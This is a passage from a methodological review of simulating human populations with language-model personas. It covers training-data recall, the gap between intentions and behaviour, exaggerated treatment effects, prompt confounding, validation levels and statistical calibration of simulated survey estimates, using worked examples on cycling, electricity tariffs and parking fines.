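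The shuffled and unshuffled versions contain the same people, so the test shows that the simulation captures differences between constituencies, but not that its results for Scotland as a whole are right. An error of nine points means that about one vote in eleven would have to change party for the simulation to match the real result in the average constituency. Some of that error is chance, since even a random sample of 300 real voters from a constituency would miss its party shares by about five points if six parties split the vote. The evidence still lacks a comparison with the constituency's result at the previous election, adjusted for the latest national polls, which is where a human forecaster would start.

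Post-cutoff tests also rule out recall only for models trained before the election. A model trained in 2027 will have the Scottish results in its training data. Publishing predictions before the vote makes the most of each election and prevents researchers from choosing the wording that happens to fit the result.

### When recall is harmless

One could reply that recall doesn't matter if the simulation is right. If someone wants to know how Turkey voted, a remembered result is a correct answer. Silicon sampling is also based on the idea that a model has absorbed facts about how different people think, so it would make no sense to forbid the model from using its training data.

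This argument holds for general knowledge. A model that has learned how older and younger Scots tend to differ, and applies this to the personas, is doing what the method requires. The argument also holds for remembered totals if the aim is to describe the present and the figure is still correct, but then the personas add nothing, and looking the figure up would be cheaper and safer. Recall also works best for countries with plenty of polls and official statistics, whereas a simulated population would be most useful for small towns, minorities and poorly surveyed countries, where recall is weakest.

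The reply fails for forecasts because a remembered figure stays the same when the world changes. For example, recorded larceny-theft in the US fell between 2023 and 2024, so a model that repeated the 2023 rate for 2024 would overestimate it by about 8%. That error is smaller than the one in Qwen's simulated theft rate for Country A, so the repeated rate would look like a good forecast. But it is no better than assuming that nothing will change, and it can never predict a rise or a fall.

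Recall also makes backtests a misleading guide to future accuracy. Özkan's single request came within 0.051 of a result that probably appeared many times in the model's training data. For the next Turkish election, the model will have no result to recall and will have to rely on earlier elections and any polls it was trained on. Only the 0.454 in his backtest came from simulating individual voters.

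## From survey answers to real behaviour and responses to new policies

Researchers compare most simulated populations with surveys. This is an easier test than forecasting an election, where the official count shows whether a prediction about behaviour was right. If the survey totals match, the personas as a group answer as people do. Researchers need separate evidence to know whether people act on those answers, and whether the personas would react to a new price or law as people would.

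### What people say and what they do

What people say about their behaviour often differs from what they do. In a 2006 review of 47 experiments, Webb and Sheeran found that programmes that strengthened intentions by 0.66 standard deviations changed behaviour by only 0.36. Murphy and colleagues compared what people say they would pay for something with what they do pay, and in the median study the stated amount was 1.35 times the real one. Kormos and Gifford found a correlation of 0.46 between people's reports of their environmental behaviour and observed or metered records of it, so the reports account for only about a fifth of the variation. According to Kutzner and colleagues, the gap between intention and behaviour widens when the behaviour demands more of people.

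Suppose 40% of a town's adults say they will go to a clinic for a flu vaccination, but only 30% go. A simulated population that reproduces the survey perfectly would overestimate clinic visits by ten percentage points. To predict visits accurately, it would need to include the right number of people who intend to go but don't.

Many people fail to take up an offer because they never heard of it, misunderstood it or gave up on the form. Language models may be especially bad at simulating these people. Kutzner and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Kumar and colleagues, which found that models trained to answer helpfully struggle to act incapable when told to. Kutzner and colleagues expect personas to overestimate uptake most in the groups where these reasons for missing out are common.

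### Belief and sharing

In *Overstating Attitudes, Ignoring Networks*, Choi, Young and Ferrara (2026) measured how strongly simulated respondents' beliefs are linked to what they say they would do. They surveyed 1,571 people online, using a US survey on health, another on climate change, and a South Korean survey on pandemic politics. Participants rated the accuracy of false claims, such as that vaccinated people emit Bluetooth signals, and said how willing they were to share them. Language models then answered the same questions from profiles that listed each participant's demographics, attitudes and details of the people they talk to.

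| | Health | Climate | Politics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between belief and willingness to share, people | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| Same correlation, simulated | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Variation in belief that the profile explains, people | 7% | 10% | 23% |
| Same share, simulated | 83% | 76% | 74% |

Real people sometimes share things they doubt, to amuse their friends or to show which side they are on, but the simulated respondents hardly ever did. If the link between belief and sharing is causal, a campaign that lowered belief in false climate claims by one standard deviation would lower willingness to share them by about 0.4 standard deviations among real people, but by almost one standard deviation in the simulation. The models also made almost no use of the information about each person's social contacts, although it helped predict the human answers.

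Part of the difference arises because Choi and colleagues averaged the answers of all their models before calculating these figures, which removes random variation from the simulated answers but not from the human ones. The European study described earlier did not average answers and still found that profiles explain far too much of what models answer, so averaging is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

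Willingness to share is also only a statement. What people actually post is a further step away, and nobody in these surveys posted anything.

### A flight-booking task

Özkan moved closer to real behaviour by giving personas a task. He had the model GLM-5.2 act as travellers, with profiles drawn from his Turkish survey respondents, and use a booking program to book a flight from Istanbul to Berlin. The personas chose the cheapest option in 80% of the 60 bookings and paid for comfort in the other 20%.

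| Persona's income | Bookings | Cheapest | Comfort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 2 | 100% | 0% |
| Middle | 27 | 93% | 7% |
| High | 31 | 68% | 32% |

Comfort choices rise with income, as expected. Low-income travellers made only two bookings, so the evidence comes from the other groups, where 2 of 27 middle-income and 10 of 31 high-income travellers chose comfort. If income made no difference, a gap at least this large in the expected direction would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because an earlier run with 30 bookings suggested almost no effect.

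Özkan concludes that a persona's survey profile shifts a model's strong default without overriding it. He had no record of what real Turkish travellers book, so he couldn't tell whether the default is wrong, and plenty of real travellers also take the cheapest flight. But an airline that used these personas to decide how many comfortable seats to offer would get an answer that depended mostly on GLM-5.2's default.

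### Tests against recorded behaviour

Some studies have checked synthetic samples against real-world behaviour. The Scottish election test compared its results with real votes, and the crime simulations used police records, which are flawed. Several studies of social media and shopping have also used recorded behaviour, although most don't draw their personas from a census. Kutzner and colleagues were therefore slightly too pessimistic when they wrote in September 2026 that, to their knowledge, researchers had checked the behaviour of synthetic samples only against laboratory tasks and economic games.

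Münker, Schwager and Rettinger (2025), in *Don't Trust Generative Agents to Mimic Communication on Social Networks*, had a small Llama model write replies in place of real X users and compared them with the users' actual replies, scoring the overlap in wording from 0 to 1. When the model saw only examples of a user's earlier replies, the score was 0.019 in English. Extra training on users' replies raised it to 0.239 in English but only to 0.021 in German. Shared wording is a strict test, since two people can express the same view in different words, but the gap between the languages is a good reason to validate a simulation in the setting where it will be used. *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction* (2026) also compared agents with real reactions on social media, and found that their predictive ability was modest but genuine.

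For shopping, *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026) measured simulated users against real purchase outcomes. The failure named in its title is what one would expect from models that struggle to imitate people who don't act. *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing* (2026) accepts that the raw purchase probabilities may be biased and corrects them with past sales. The correction has one setting for the overall level and one for how strongly the model's probabilities differ from one another. A formula that works this way is

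logit(p) = a + b × logit(q), where logit(x) = ln(x ÷ (1 − x))

Here q is the model's probability and p is the corrected one. Suppose the model says that 80% of shoppers would buy a product at $2 and 60% at $3, and that past sales give a = −2 and b = 0.5. The corrected figures are 21% and 14%. Shoppers still buy more at the lower price, but demand is about a quarter of what the model predicted. The method also uses past sales to estimate how much weight each persona gets, so census shares no longer determine who is in the population. This makes sense for a shop, but the result is a sales model built from personas. A fair test would compare its predictions with sales at prices not used in the correction.

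*Organizing LLM Inference for Aggregate Predictions from Behavioral Data*, published in October 2026, moves further in this direction. It uses a language model to predict how a price or promotion would do from real customers' browsing, searches and time spent on a page, rather than from a description such as "45-year-old office worker". None of these shopping and social media studies tests whether a census-based population responds to a policy change as the real one did.

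### Do simulated people respond to changes as real people do?

The response to a change is the difference between what people do with it and what they would have done without it. An experiment estimates this difference, called the treatment effect, by randomly assigning people to one condition or the other and comparing the averages. A simulation can closely match current average behaviour and still get the treatment effect wrong, as *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects* (2026) argues.

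In the largest comparison with published experiments, Cui, Li and Zhou (2025) had GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 take the place of the participants in 156 studies from psychology and management. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) reports that the models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects. They also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in humans. According to *Evaluating LLMs as Human Surrogates in Controlled Experiments* (2026), the models reproduced only 46 to 63% of interaction effects, where the size of one effect depends on another factor. These effects matter a lot for policy because a subsidy might, for example, work only for homeowners.

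Suppose a health agency has 100 possible messages, 50 of which work. At the two headline rates, a simulation would find a significant effect for about 41 of the messages that work and 42 of those that don't, so a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence that a message works. This calculation is rough because the two rates may come from different models and some of the original studies may have missed real effects. The direction of a simulated effect is more useful, since it is usually correct when a real effect exists.

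Simulated effects also tend to be too large, partly because simulated people differ too little from one another. Researchers usually express an effect in standard deviations. If the simulated people's answers have half the standard deviation of real people's answers, the simulated effect measured this way will be twice as large as the real one, even if the raw difference is exactly right.

Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, tested GPT-4 on 70 survey experiments with nationally representative American samples, covering 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 simulated participants' answers in each condition, and the researchers compared the conditions to get predicted effects. These correlated strongly with the real effects, about as well as the pooled forecasts of human judges did. An earlier version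 of the study, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation stayed high for studies that were unpublished when GPT-4's training data ended, so recall can't explain the result. It was lower, though similar to that of expert forecasters, for 606 effects from 15 megastudies, which are very large experiments that test many interventions at once.

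But GPT-4 systematically overestimated the size of the effects, and a correlation doesn't measure this error. If three messages actually raise support for a policy by 1, 2 and 4 points and the simulation predicts 3, 6 and 12, the correlation is perfect. A government could use these predictions to pick the most effective message, but it would expect three times the real benefit when deciding whether that message is worth its price.

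The same combination appeared in Park and colleagues' five experiments on AI copies of their participants. When the model had people's interviews and survey answers, the simulated effects correlated at 0.92 with the human ones but were several times too large. With only five studies, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.2 to 0.99. One of the five experiments had no significant effect in people, but personas with only demographics produced a significant effect of 0.23 standard deviations.

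#### Newer models

Larger and newer models generally do better. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) covers nine laboratory experiments from operations management. A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters failed to replicate six of them, while one with 72 billion replicated seven. Nearly all the models failed to replicate at least one, most often an experiment on how waiting time affects whether people buy.

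The best recent evidence comes from models that forecast effects directly, without personas. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave models the published plans of economics trials and asked for the size of each effect. She tested each model only on trials whose results came out after its training cutoff. On 862 questions from 21 papers, GPT-6 Astra's median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for predicting the average effect in the other papers. The model's mean squared error was about half that of always predicting no effect.

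The exaggeration has also mostly gone. When Astra and two recent Anthropic models forecast one effect to be 0.10 standard deviations larger than another, it turned out to be about 0.09 larger. Vivalt didn't run the same trials with personas, so it isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from better models and how much from asking directly. Her sample also contains only trials with detailed public plans, which may be easier to forecast than a policy described in one paragraph of a manifesto. Still, someone who only needs a policy's average effect should ask a current model directly as well as simulating a population, and prefer the simulation only with good reason.

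Field experiments are the closest match to policy because they measure what people do in ordinary life. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models* (Chen, Hu and Lu, 2025) reports 78% accuracy in predicting the outcomes of 276 field experiments. The experiments came from the economics literature, so some of that accuracy may reflect recall of published results. Predictions were less accurate for experiments on ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas, so simulations of crime may also be less reliable.

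Developers have also begun to train models on such experiments. *A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) trains its model on 63 of the studies in Cui and colleagues' collection, so a high score on those studies would be weak evidence that the model can predict new ones.

### When one changed sentence changes the whole scene

In a simulated experiment, changing one detail of the prompt can also change the persona. The model fills in whatever the prompt leaves out about the persona's life, and a different price can change what it fills in. A person answering a survey has the same job, town and memories whichever price the researcher puts on the form.

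Suppose a city wants to know how many drivers would park illegally if the fine rose from $50 to $250. A researcher runs the personas once with each fine. Higher fines are more common in large cities, where parking is scarce and more people park illegally. Suppose also that the higher fine cuts illegal parking by ten percentage points everywhere, and that the model treats a $50 fine as a sign of a small town and a $250 fine as a sign of a large city.

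| Share parking illegally | $50 fine | $250 fine | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small town | 20% | 10% | −10 points |
| Large city | 40% | 30% | −10 points |
| Chance that the model assumes a large city | 20% | 80% | |
| Simulated result | 24% | 26% | +2 points |

In the simulation, higher fines slightly increase illegal parking, even though the model is right about both places. The fine could also change the year the model assumes, since fines rise over time, or the kind of person it assumes, since a profile that mentions a large fine may suggest a driver with a record. In the crime study, a threat of seven years in prison may similarly have led the model to assume a harsher country.

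In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2023) found this kind of confounding in a test with 40 grocery products. They varied each product's price from zero to twice the normal level and asked GPT-4o mini to fill in other details of the scene. At higher prices, the model also filled in a higher price for the customer's last purchase, a higher price for the rival product and a longer time until the product expired. They then asked 1,000 Americans whether they would buy the products at randomly chosen prices. As the price rose, the share of people who would buy fell steadily, while the share of simulated customers who would buy rose at first and then fell.

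Gui and Toubia trace the problem to an ambiguous question. "What do people do when the price is $5?" can mean what they do in shops that happen to charge $5, written P(Y | D), or what they would do if someone set the price at $5 and changed nothing else, written P(Y | do(D)). Training data mostly contains evidence of the first kind. Even a better model will give the wrong answer if it interprets the question in the first sense when the user meant the second.

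### Keeping everything else the same

One remedy is to state the details that the model would otherwise guess. For the parking study, both versions of the prompt could give the town and the date, and state that the fine was $50 until last month, that the number of wardens has not changed, and that the council has reviewed the fine. In one version the council keeps the fine at $50, and in the other it raises the fine to $250. The model can then infer much less about the town or the year from the new figure. Both versions mention the review because a review might itself suggest that illegal parking has become a problem.

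Adding details to a prompt can also make the simulation less realistic. When Gui and Toubia fixed the price of a rival drink in the prompt, the simulated customers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the rival and refused it otherwise, whereas real shoppers often don't check the rival's price. The researchers also gradually increased the number of personal traits in each profile from 14 to 30. Accuracy improved at first and then got worse, probably because the model gave too much weight to whatever the prompt mentioned.

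Their preferred remedy is to describe the experiment to the model, including that the price is random and the range it comes from. This reduced the average error for every model they tried, up to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For GPT-4o mini, the average error in the share of buyers fell from 53 points to 40, which is still far too large for setting prices. Training the same model on human answers about other types of product cut the error to 13 points, and doing both cut it to 11.

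The comparison is flawed because the ordinary prompt asked the model to act as a customer, while the improved one asked it to act as an expert predicting customers' behaviour. Some of the gain may therefore come from no longer having the model play a customer, which would fit with the success of direct forecasts.

Researchers also need to know how much results vary when nothing relevant changes. Kutzner and colleagues recommend a same-condition comparison, in which copies of the same personas face the same condition twice. If 1,000 personas answer independently and are about equally likely to say yes or no, the two runs will typically differ by about two points through chance alone, so a three-point effect is weak evidence. Rewording can move the answers by more than chance does, so a separate placebo run, like the one in Özkan's recall tests, should change something irrelevant, such as the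 name of the street.

Liu, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Causal Mechanisms with Generative Agent-Based Models*, added one behavioural rule at a time to simulated societies and compared each run with a matched run that had the same model, profiles and starting conditions but no rule. They repeated this with different models and different wordings of the same rule. Of 23 rules, 12 had an effect clearly in the predicted direction. But different wordings of a rule about disliking inequality moved cooperation in opposite directions, and moving a sentence within the profile could change its effect. Running more personas wouldn't have revealed this, because every persona in a run reads the same wording. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) similarly found that a single persona sentence could erase, weaken or reverse a classic psychological effect.

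Sometimes the researcher introduces the confounding. Özkan expected personas to buy an in-flight meal more often on long flights, but at first two of his three models showed no difference. His long flight cost 16,000 lira and his short one 1,600, so the long flight used up most of the budget and gave the personas good reason to skip the meal. When he varied the flight's length and the money left in the budget separately, personas in all three models bought the meal more often on long flights, by 10 to 42 percentage points.

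### An electricity tariff checked against meter data

Kutzner and colleagues outline a policy case where good records exist. An electricity supplier wants owners of electric cars to charge when plenty of renewable power is available, and considers a tariff that is cheaper in those hours. The behaviour is when charging starts, which meters record. Kutzner and colleagues give no results, so the figures here are invented.

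Suppose the cheap hours are from 1 to 5 a.m. The supplier offers the new tariff to a random 1,000 of its 2,000 customers who charge a car at home, and the rest keep the old one. Before the trial ends, the supplier simulates both groups using the same personas and files the predictions. The prompts for both tariffs give the same date, weather, car and battery level, and state that the supplier has reviewed its prices. Otherwise, the model might respond to a higher evening price as if there were an energy crisis, in which people save electricity for other reasons.

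| Share of charging that starts in the cheap hours | Meters, old tariff | Meters, new tariff | Simulated, old tariff | Simulated, new tariff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charger with a timer (60% of customers) | 30% | 50% | 28% | 78% |
| Ordinary socket (40% of customers) | 10% | 15% | 12% | 52% |
| All customers | 22% | 36% | 22% | 68% |

Under the old tariff, the simulation gets the total right and is off by two points for each group. But it predicts that the new tariff will shift 46 points of charging, while the metered shift is 14. If the supplier needs a shift of 20 points to cover its costs, it will lose money by relying on the simulation. The error is largest for people without a timer, who would have to get up at night to plug in the car. The simulated customers also all read the letter about the tariff and remember it at night, which real customers may not do.

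The supplier should set its standard for success before it sees the meter data. A reasonable standard would require the simulated shift to be within five points of the real shift for each group and on the correct side of the 20-point threshold. If the share of charging in the cheap hours has a standard deviation of 35 points across households, the trial can measure the overall shift only to within about three points either way, so a much stricter standard for the total would be pointless. The standard for each group also has to allow for that group's smaller sample.

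The simulation should also be more accurate than simple alternatives, such as predicting no change, using the average shift from earlier tariff trials, or asking the model for the shift without any personas. In this example, the simulation is wrong by 32 points, while predicting no change would be wrong by 14.

Grid operators need to know how charging start times are spread, as well as the average. If every simulated customer gives the typical answer and starts charging at exactly 1 a.m., the simulation will predict a sudden new peak in demand. Real timers can cause such a peak too, but we need meter data to know how sharp it is.

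A survey that asks customers whether they would charge at night is a poor substitute for the meter data. If 60% said yes, the simulation's 68% would look accurate. Home meters also miss people who rely on public chargers. These customers often have no parking space, can least easily change when they charge, and would gain least from the tariff. To include them, the supplier would need records from the public charging points.

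## How to check a simulated population

The electricity supplier could tell that its simulation was wrong because it had meter readings, a control group and a standard set before the results came in. Most people who simulate a population have less to work with, but they can follow the same order. They first decide what would count as a match, then check the profiles, compare the simulated choices with simple predictions and with real people's choices, and only then use the total.

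Suppose a city wants to know what share of its adults ride a bicycle at least once a week, and will build a network of protected lanes if more than a third do. It draws 10,000 personas from the census, a language model answers the question as each of them, and 30% say yes. These numbers are invented.

### The claim and the target

Before running anything, the researcher should write down the claim to be tested and the decision that depends on it. A survey can test "30% of adults here cycle every week", which is a claim about a total, but the same survey can't test "protected lanes would add 20,000 weekly cyclists", which is a claim about how people would respond to a change. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) makes a similar distinction between whether a simulated sample resembles the target population and whether an experimental effect carries over from people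 to the model. A claim such as "the personas behave like our residents" is too vague to test, because no result could contradict it.

The reference statistic then has to match the simulation in units, period and population, which the crime rates in the four-country study did not. The city's automatic counters have a similar problem. They count bicycles passing a sensor, so one commuter can add ten to the weekly figure, which also includes children and visitors. A survey that asks a random sample of adults whether they have cycled in the past seven days is a better reference, as long as the prompt gives the month of the survey, since fewer people ride in January. Small differences in population are easy to miss. Song and Hong point out that the Korean personas start at age 19, although 18-year-olds can vote.

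If no reference statistic exists in the right units and nobody can collect one, the simulation remains unchecked, even if its results closely match some other figure.

### Tolerance and subgroups

Kutzner and colleagues want researchers to decide how large an error is acceptable before they look at the results. Researchers can usually base that limit on the decision at hand. A true share of 40% and a simulated share of 30% fall on opposite sides of the city's threshold, so an error of ten points is clearly too large. Suppose the city accepts up to five points.

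The survey also has sampling error. If 400 people answer and 40% say yes, the 95% margin of error is 4.8 points either way. To show that the simulation is within five points of the truth, researchers need the whole confidence interval for the difference to fall within five points of zero, so a survey of 400 could confirm only a nearly perfect match. With 1,500 people, the margin shrinks to 2.5 points, and a simulation within 2.5 points of the survey passes. Researchers often treat a difference that isn't statistically significant as a match, but that makes a simulation more likely to pass when the survey is smaller.

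Researchers should also choose the subgroups in advance, based on the decision the simulation will inform. Kutzner and colleagues recommend groups that differ in what they are able to do. For cycling, these might be people with nowhere to store a bicycle, people who live far from work and people over 70. If the sample is large enough, researchers should also check combinations of the two or three most important traits. The report should give the highest subgroup error next to the average error, because the average mostly reflects the largest groups.

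The error in a simulation's worst group can be large because of sampling noise alone. If the city split its 400 respondents into ten groups of 40, even a perfect simulation would typically appear to miss by about 14 points in its worst group. Kutzner and colleagues warn that a group with 30 human respondents is too small to support a strong claim that the simulation is accurate or inaccurate for that group.

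Human data often has too few respondents to check a simulated population's subgroups. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (Chidichimo, Jung and colleagues, 2026) ran eleven tests on nine recent models, using data from twenty human sources. In one source, only one of 400 combinations of question and demographic group had enough respondents for a subgroup check, and in another none did. Groups with too few respondents belong in the results table with the label "unknown".

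### Profiles before behaviour

Next, the researcher checks the personas' traits against official figures, including the combinations of traits that matter for the question, as the audits of the Korean personas did. For a question about cycling, these might be age by district and car ownership by district.

The order matters because weighting can correct the mix of personas but not the model's answers for them. A researcher who skips the profile check and finds a wrong total can't tell whether the mix or the answers caused the error.

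Passing this check is only a modest achievement. Song and Hong cite a Korean study that simulated election polls and found that weighting by region, sex and age barely reduced the systematic error. Weighting helps more when the weighted traits predict the answer more strongly.

### Baselines

A simulation is worth running only if it predicts better than simpler methods, and the city has at least three of those. It can use a base rate, such as last year's cycling share or the national one. It can ask the same model for the share directly, without personas. If it has some survey data, it can fit a regression that predicts cycling from age, sex and district.

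Gao, Han and Liang (2026), in *How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?*, expressed the third comparison as a number of real respondents. They had GPT-4 predict four facts about each of a set of respondents to the Panel Study of Income Dynamics, a long-running US household survey, using personas based on those respondents. They then trained standard statistical methods on more and more real respondents until these methods predicted as well as GPT-4. The number of respondents needed is the model's equivalent sample size.

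| Fact predicted | GPT-4 was worth at least this many real respondents |
|---|---|
| Owns or rents a home | 590 |
| Drinks alcohol | 41 |
| Hourly wage | 17 |
| Smokes | 1 |

These are lower limits with 95% confidence, measured against a random forest, a method that averages many decision trees. GPT-4 is an old model, and a current one would probably do better. But the rows differ so much that testing one behaviour doesn't show how accurate the model is on another. On smoking, GPT-4 was wrong about 23% of the respondents. Roughly 12% of US adults smoked in 2021, so predicting that nobody smokes would probably have been wrong about half as often.

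Chidichimo and colleagues used a different baseline, a fake population built without a language model. They drew answers to each question in a personality test at random from the real distribution of answers. This population matched people closely on every question, so matching answer frequencies one question at a time doesn't require simulating any person. But its correlations between personality traits were off by 0.17 on average, compared with 0.04 for a second fake population built with a copula to preserve the relationships between answers.

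If the personas don't beat the baselines, the researcher should drop them and use the best baseline. But if the simulation is meant to provide something the baseline can't, such as a breakdown by subgroup, the researcher has to check that breakdown instead.

### Levels of agreement with people

Kutzner and colleagues sort comparisons with real people into four diagnostic levels, L0 to L3, and add a test of experimental effects (E) and a behavioural criterion (C). The last column of the table gives the practical consequence of a failure.

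| Level | What to compare | Standard for passing | If the simulation fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0, location | The share or average | Within the tolerance fixed in advance | The total is unusable without correction |
| L1, dispersion | How much answers vary | Neither less nor more than among people | It can't show how large minorities are |
| L2, response process | Answers to repeated, reworded or reordered questions | About as inconsistent as people | It can't test question wordings |
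| L3, structure | Correlations between answers and traits | Like the human ones, and no tidier | It can't explain who holds which view |
| E, experimental effects | The change when conditions change | Right direction and roughly the right size | It can't forecast the effect of a policy |
| C, behaviour | What people did, from records if possible | At least as good as the baselines, and accurate within each subgroup | Its claims cover only what people say |

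A simulation can fail the standards for L1 to L3 by being too consistent as well as by being too inconsistent. In a study that Kutzner and colleagues cite, people rated their satisfaction with life in general and with one part of it. The correlation between the two ratings was about 0.32 when the general question came first and 0.67 when it came second. A simulated population that shows the same correlation in both orders is more consistent than real people, and it would not reveal that the order of the questions affects the results.

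Current models often fail by answering more consistently than people do. When Chidichimo and colleagues repeated personality questions, people gave the same answer about 73% of the time. The models ranged from 54% to 99%, and seven of the nine were above the human figure. When the questions were reworded without changing their meaning, people gave the same answer 85% of the time, while eight of the nine models always did. The researchers also asked people and models how strongly they would believe something if 50%, 75%, 90%, 97% or 99% of scientists agreed on it. About 48% of people, but none of the models, lowered their belief at least once as the agreement rose.

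Simulated populations can also get the spread of answers and the relationships between variables wrong. On an immigration question with eleven possible positions, people used all eleven, but OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol used only positions 6 to 10. On a question about choosing between gambles, people's answers had a correlation of about 0.28 with their numeracy, compared with 0.11 when the same model answered from demographic profiles. A researcher using the simulated answers to study how numeracy affects financial decisions would find a correlation less than half as strong as the real one.

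To test experimental effects, the benchmark varied who presented a policy argument and measured how this changed the argument's rating on a scale from 0 to 10. The average human effect was 0.52 points. The average error in the simulated effects ranged from 0.23 for Grok 4.3 to 1.10 for Claude Opus 5, and for several models it was as large as the human effect.

No model was best at everything. Qwen3.8-27B came closest to people's answer frequencies on a set of personality questions, although its total variation distance was still 0.38. But it agreed with contradictory statements about itself 24% of the time, compared with 8% for people. An overall ranking is therefore little help, and researchers have to choose a model using the test that their claim depends on. Chidichimo and colleagues deliberately set no universal pass mark.

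#### How much each use requires

Kutzner and colleagues set out which levels each of the three uses of simulated populations requires. Exploring requires L0 to L2 for each relevant subgroup. Substituting for a human sample also requires L3, tests of experimental effects on known cases, and some human data to correct the estimates. Predicting requires C.

The requirement for exploring seems too strict. Most simulations fail at L1, so taken literally, the requirement would forbid nearly all exploratory use, even when a follow-up study with real people would catch the mistakes. The requirement for predicting is well justified, and very few studies meet it.

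One untested prediction of the framework is that a simulation's fidelity at L3 will be at most weakly related to how well it predicts behaviour. If that is right, a researcher can't replace the behavioural test with a good set of correlations.

Four of the seven people who wrote these standards are founders or employees of Artificial Societies, a London company that sells simulated audiences, and the company paid for the working time of the other three. It also produced the benchmark. The authors disclose this, and their twelve-item reporting checklist includes who ran a validation and what ties they have to the product. Despite the authors' own ties, the framework is strict enough that most published simulations would fail it. But a standard such as "approximate size" has no number in it, so a seller could interpret it generously. This is another reason to fix the tolerance in advance and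 to prefer a validator who doesn't sell the product.

### Repetition and held-out data

The result of a single simulation run might be very different under another reasonable set-up. In the study of analytic flexibility mentioned near the beginning, conclusions varied widely across 252 defensible set-ups. Researchers should therefore list several prompts, at least two models and a few repeated runs before starting, and report the whole range of results.

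In the cycling example, five prompts, three models and two runs would give 30 estimates. Random error with 10,000 personas is about half a point, so if the estimates range from 22% to 41%, the differences come from the set-up. If the range extends well above and below the city's threshold, the simulation can't be used to determine whether the true figure meets it. Averaging the 30 estimates would hide the disagreement without resolving it, because all the models may share the same error.

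Placebo changes and post-cutoff events, which help to rule out recall, also belong at this stage. The last check uses held-out data, meaning human data that played no part in building the personas, choosing the prompt or training the model. The researcher sets this data aside at the start and uses it once. If a simulation does well in the earlier tests but fails this one, its earlier success probably came from choices that happened to suit the earlier data. A researcher who then adjusts the prompt needs new data for the second test, because the first set has influenced the prompt.

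Hullman and colleagues describe a way to make such a test more informative. Manning and Horton used it in 2025. They defined a finite set of scenarios by varying the settings of a task, such as the number of players in a game, and collected human answers for a random sample of these. They used one part of the sample to choose the best prompts and another to measure accuracy. Because the sample is random, the measured accuracy applies to the entire set, with a confidence interval, even if the model has memorised some of the scenarios. It doesn't apply to scenarios outside the set.

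A passed test also goes out of date, because AI companies update their models, sometimes without notice, and the population changes. The report should therefore name the model version and the date. Münker and colleagues recommend publishing the measured realism next to every finding from a simulation, so that readers can treat it as a kind of confidence score.

### Resemblance or calibration

The checks so far test whether simulated answers resemble human ones. Hullman and colleagues call this heuristic validation. A researcher shows that the model matches people in one setting, then relies on it in another where no human data exist. They argue that this can be useful for exploring but can't justify a firm conclusion, however close the match.

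One reason is that accuracy varies between topics. In the collection of 156 psychology and management studies described earlier, the share of main effects that the models reproduced dropped from 77% to 42% for studies of socially sensitive topics, such as race and gender. A researcher who had checked a model only on neutral topics would have greatly overestimated its accuracy on sensitive ones.

The other reason is mathematical. Hullman and colleagues draw on work by Ludwig and colleagues, which sets two conditions for using a model's answers in place of human ones. The model must not have trained on any of the scenarios to which the researcher wants to generalise, and its errors must not distort the quantity the researcher is estimating. A highly accurate model can still fail the second condition, because errors that cancel out in a total can distort the gap between two groups.

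Even small errors can badly distort an analysis. Egami and colleagues simulated a regression on a model's labels that were right 90% of the time. The result was off by about 30%, and the 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time. A researcher could check the second condition only by comparing the model's errors with real answers to the same question, and anyone who already knew that the condition held would have little need for the simulation.

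The alternative is statistical calibration, in which the researcher asks a sample of real people the same question, measures how far the model's answers differ from theirs, and uses the difference to correct the simulated estimate. This works even if the model is biased, because it estimates the bias instead of assuming it is small.

### The corrected estimate

Suppose the city asks 400 adults, drawn at random from the population register, whether they cycle every week, and 160 (40%) say yes. The city then writes a persona for each of the 400, covering the same traits as the census-based personas, and the model's answer is yes for 124 of them (31%). Its answer differs from the person's own in 140 cases (35%).

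| | Model says yes | Model says no |
|---|---|---|
| Person cycles weekly | 72 | 88 |
| Person doesn't | 52 | 188 |

On people whose answers are known, the model's share is nine points too low. Adding nine points to the 30% from the 10,000 personas gives 39%. This step is called rectification, and the general formula is

corrected share = H + λ × (S − M)

H is the share among the real people (40%), M is the model's share for the same people (31%), and S is the share among the 10,000 personas (30%). The weight λ controls how much the estimate relies on the model. If λ is 0, the estimate is the survey's 40%. If λ is 1, the full correction applies, and the estimate is 40 + (30 − 31) = 39%.

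Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced this approach as prediction-powered inference in 2023. *Rectification Difficulty and Optimal Sample Allocation in LLM-Augmented Surveys* (2026) explains that survey statisticians have long used a related method, which combines a carefully drawn human sample with a model's predictions to get more precise estimates.

The variance of the corrected estimate shows whether the personas helped:

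variance = λ² × Var(ŷ) ÷ N + Var(y − λŷ) ÷ n

Here y is a real person's answer (1 for yes, 0 for no), ŷ is the model's answer for that person, n is the number of real people and N is the number of personas. The first term is tiny because N is 10,000. The second term depends on how well the model predicts each person's answer.

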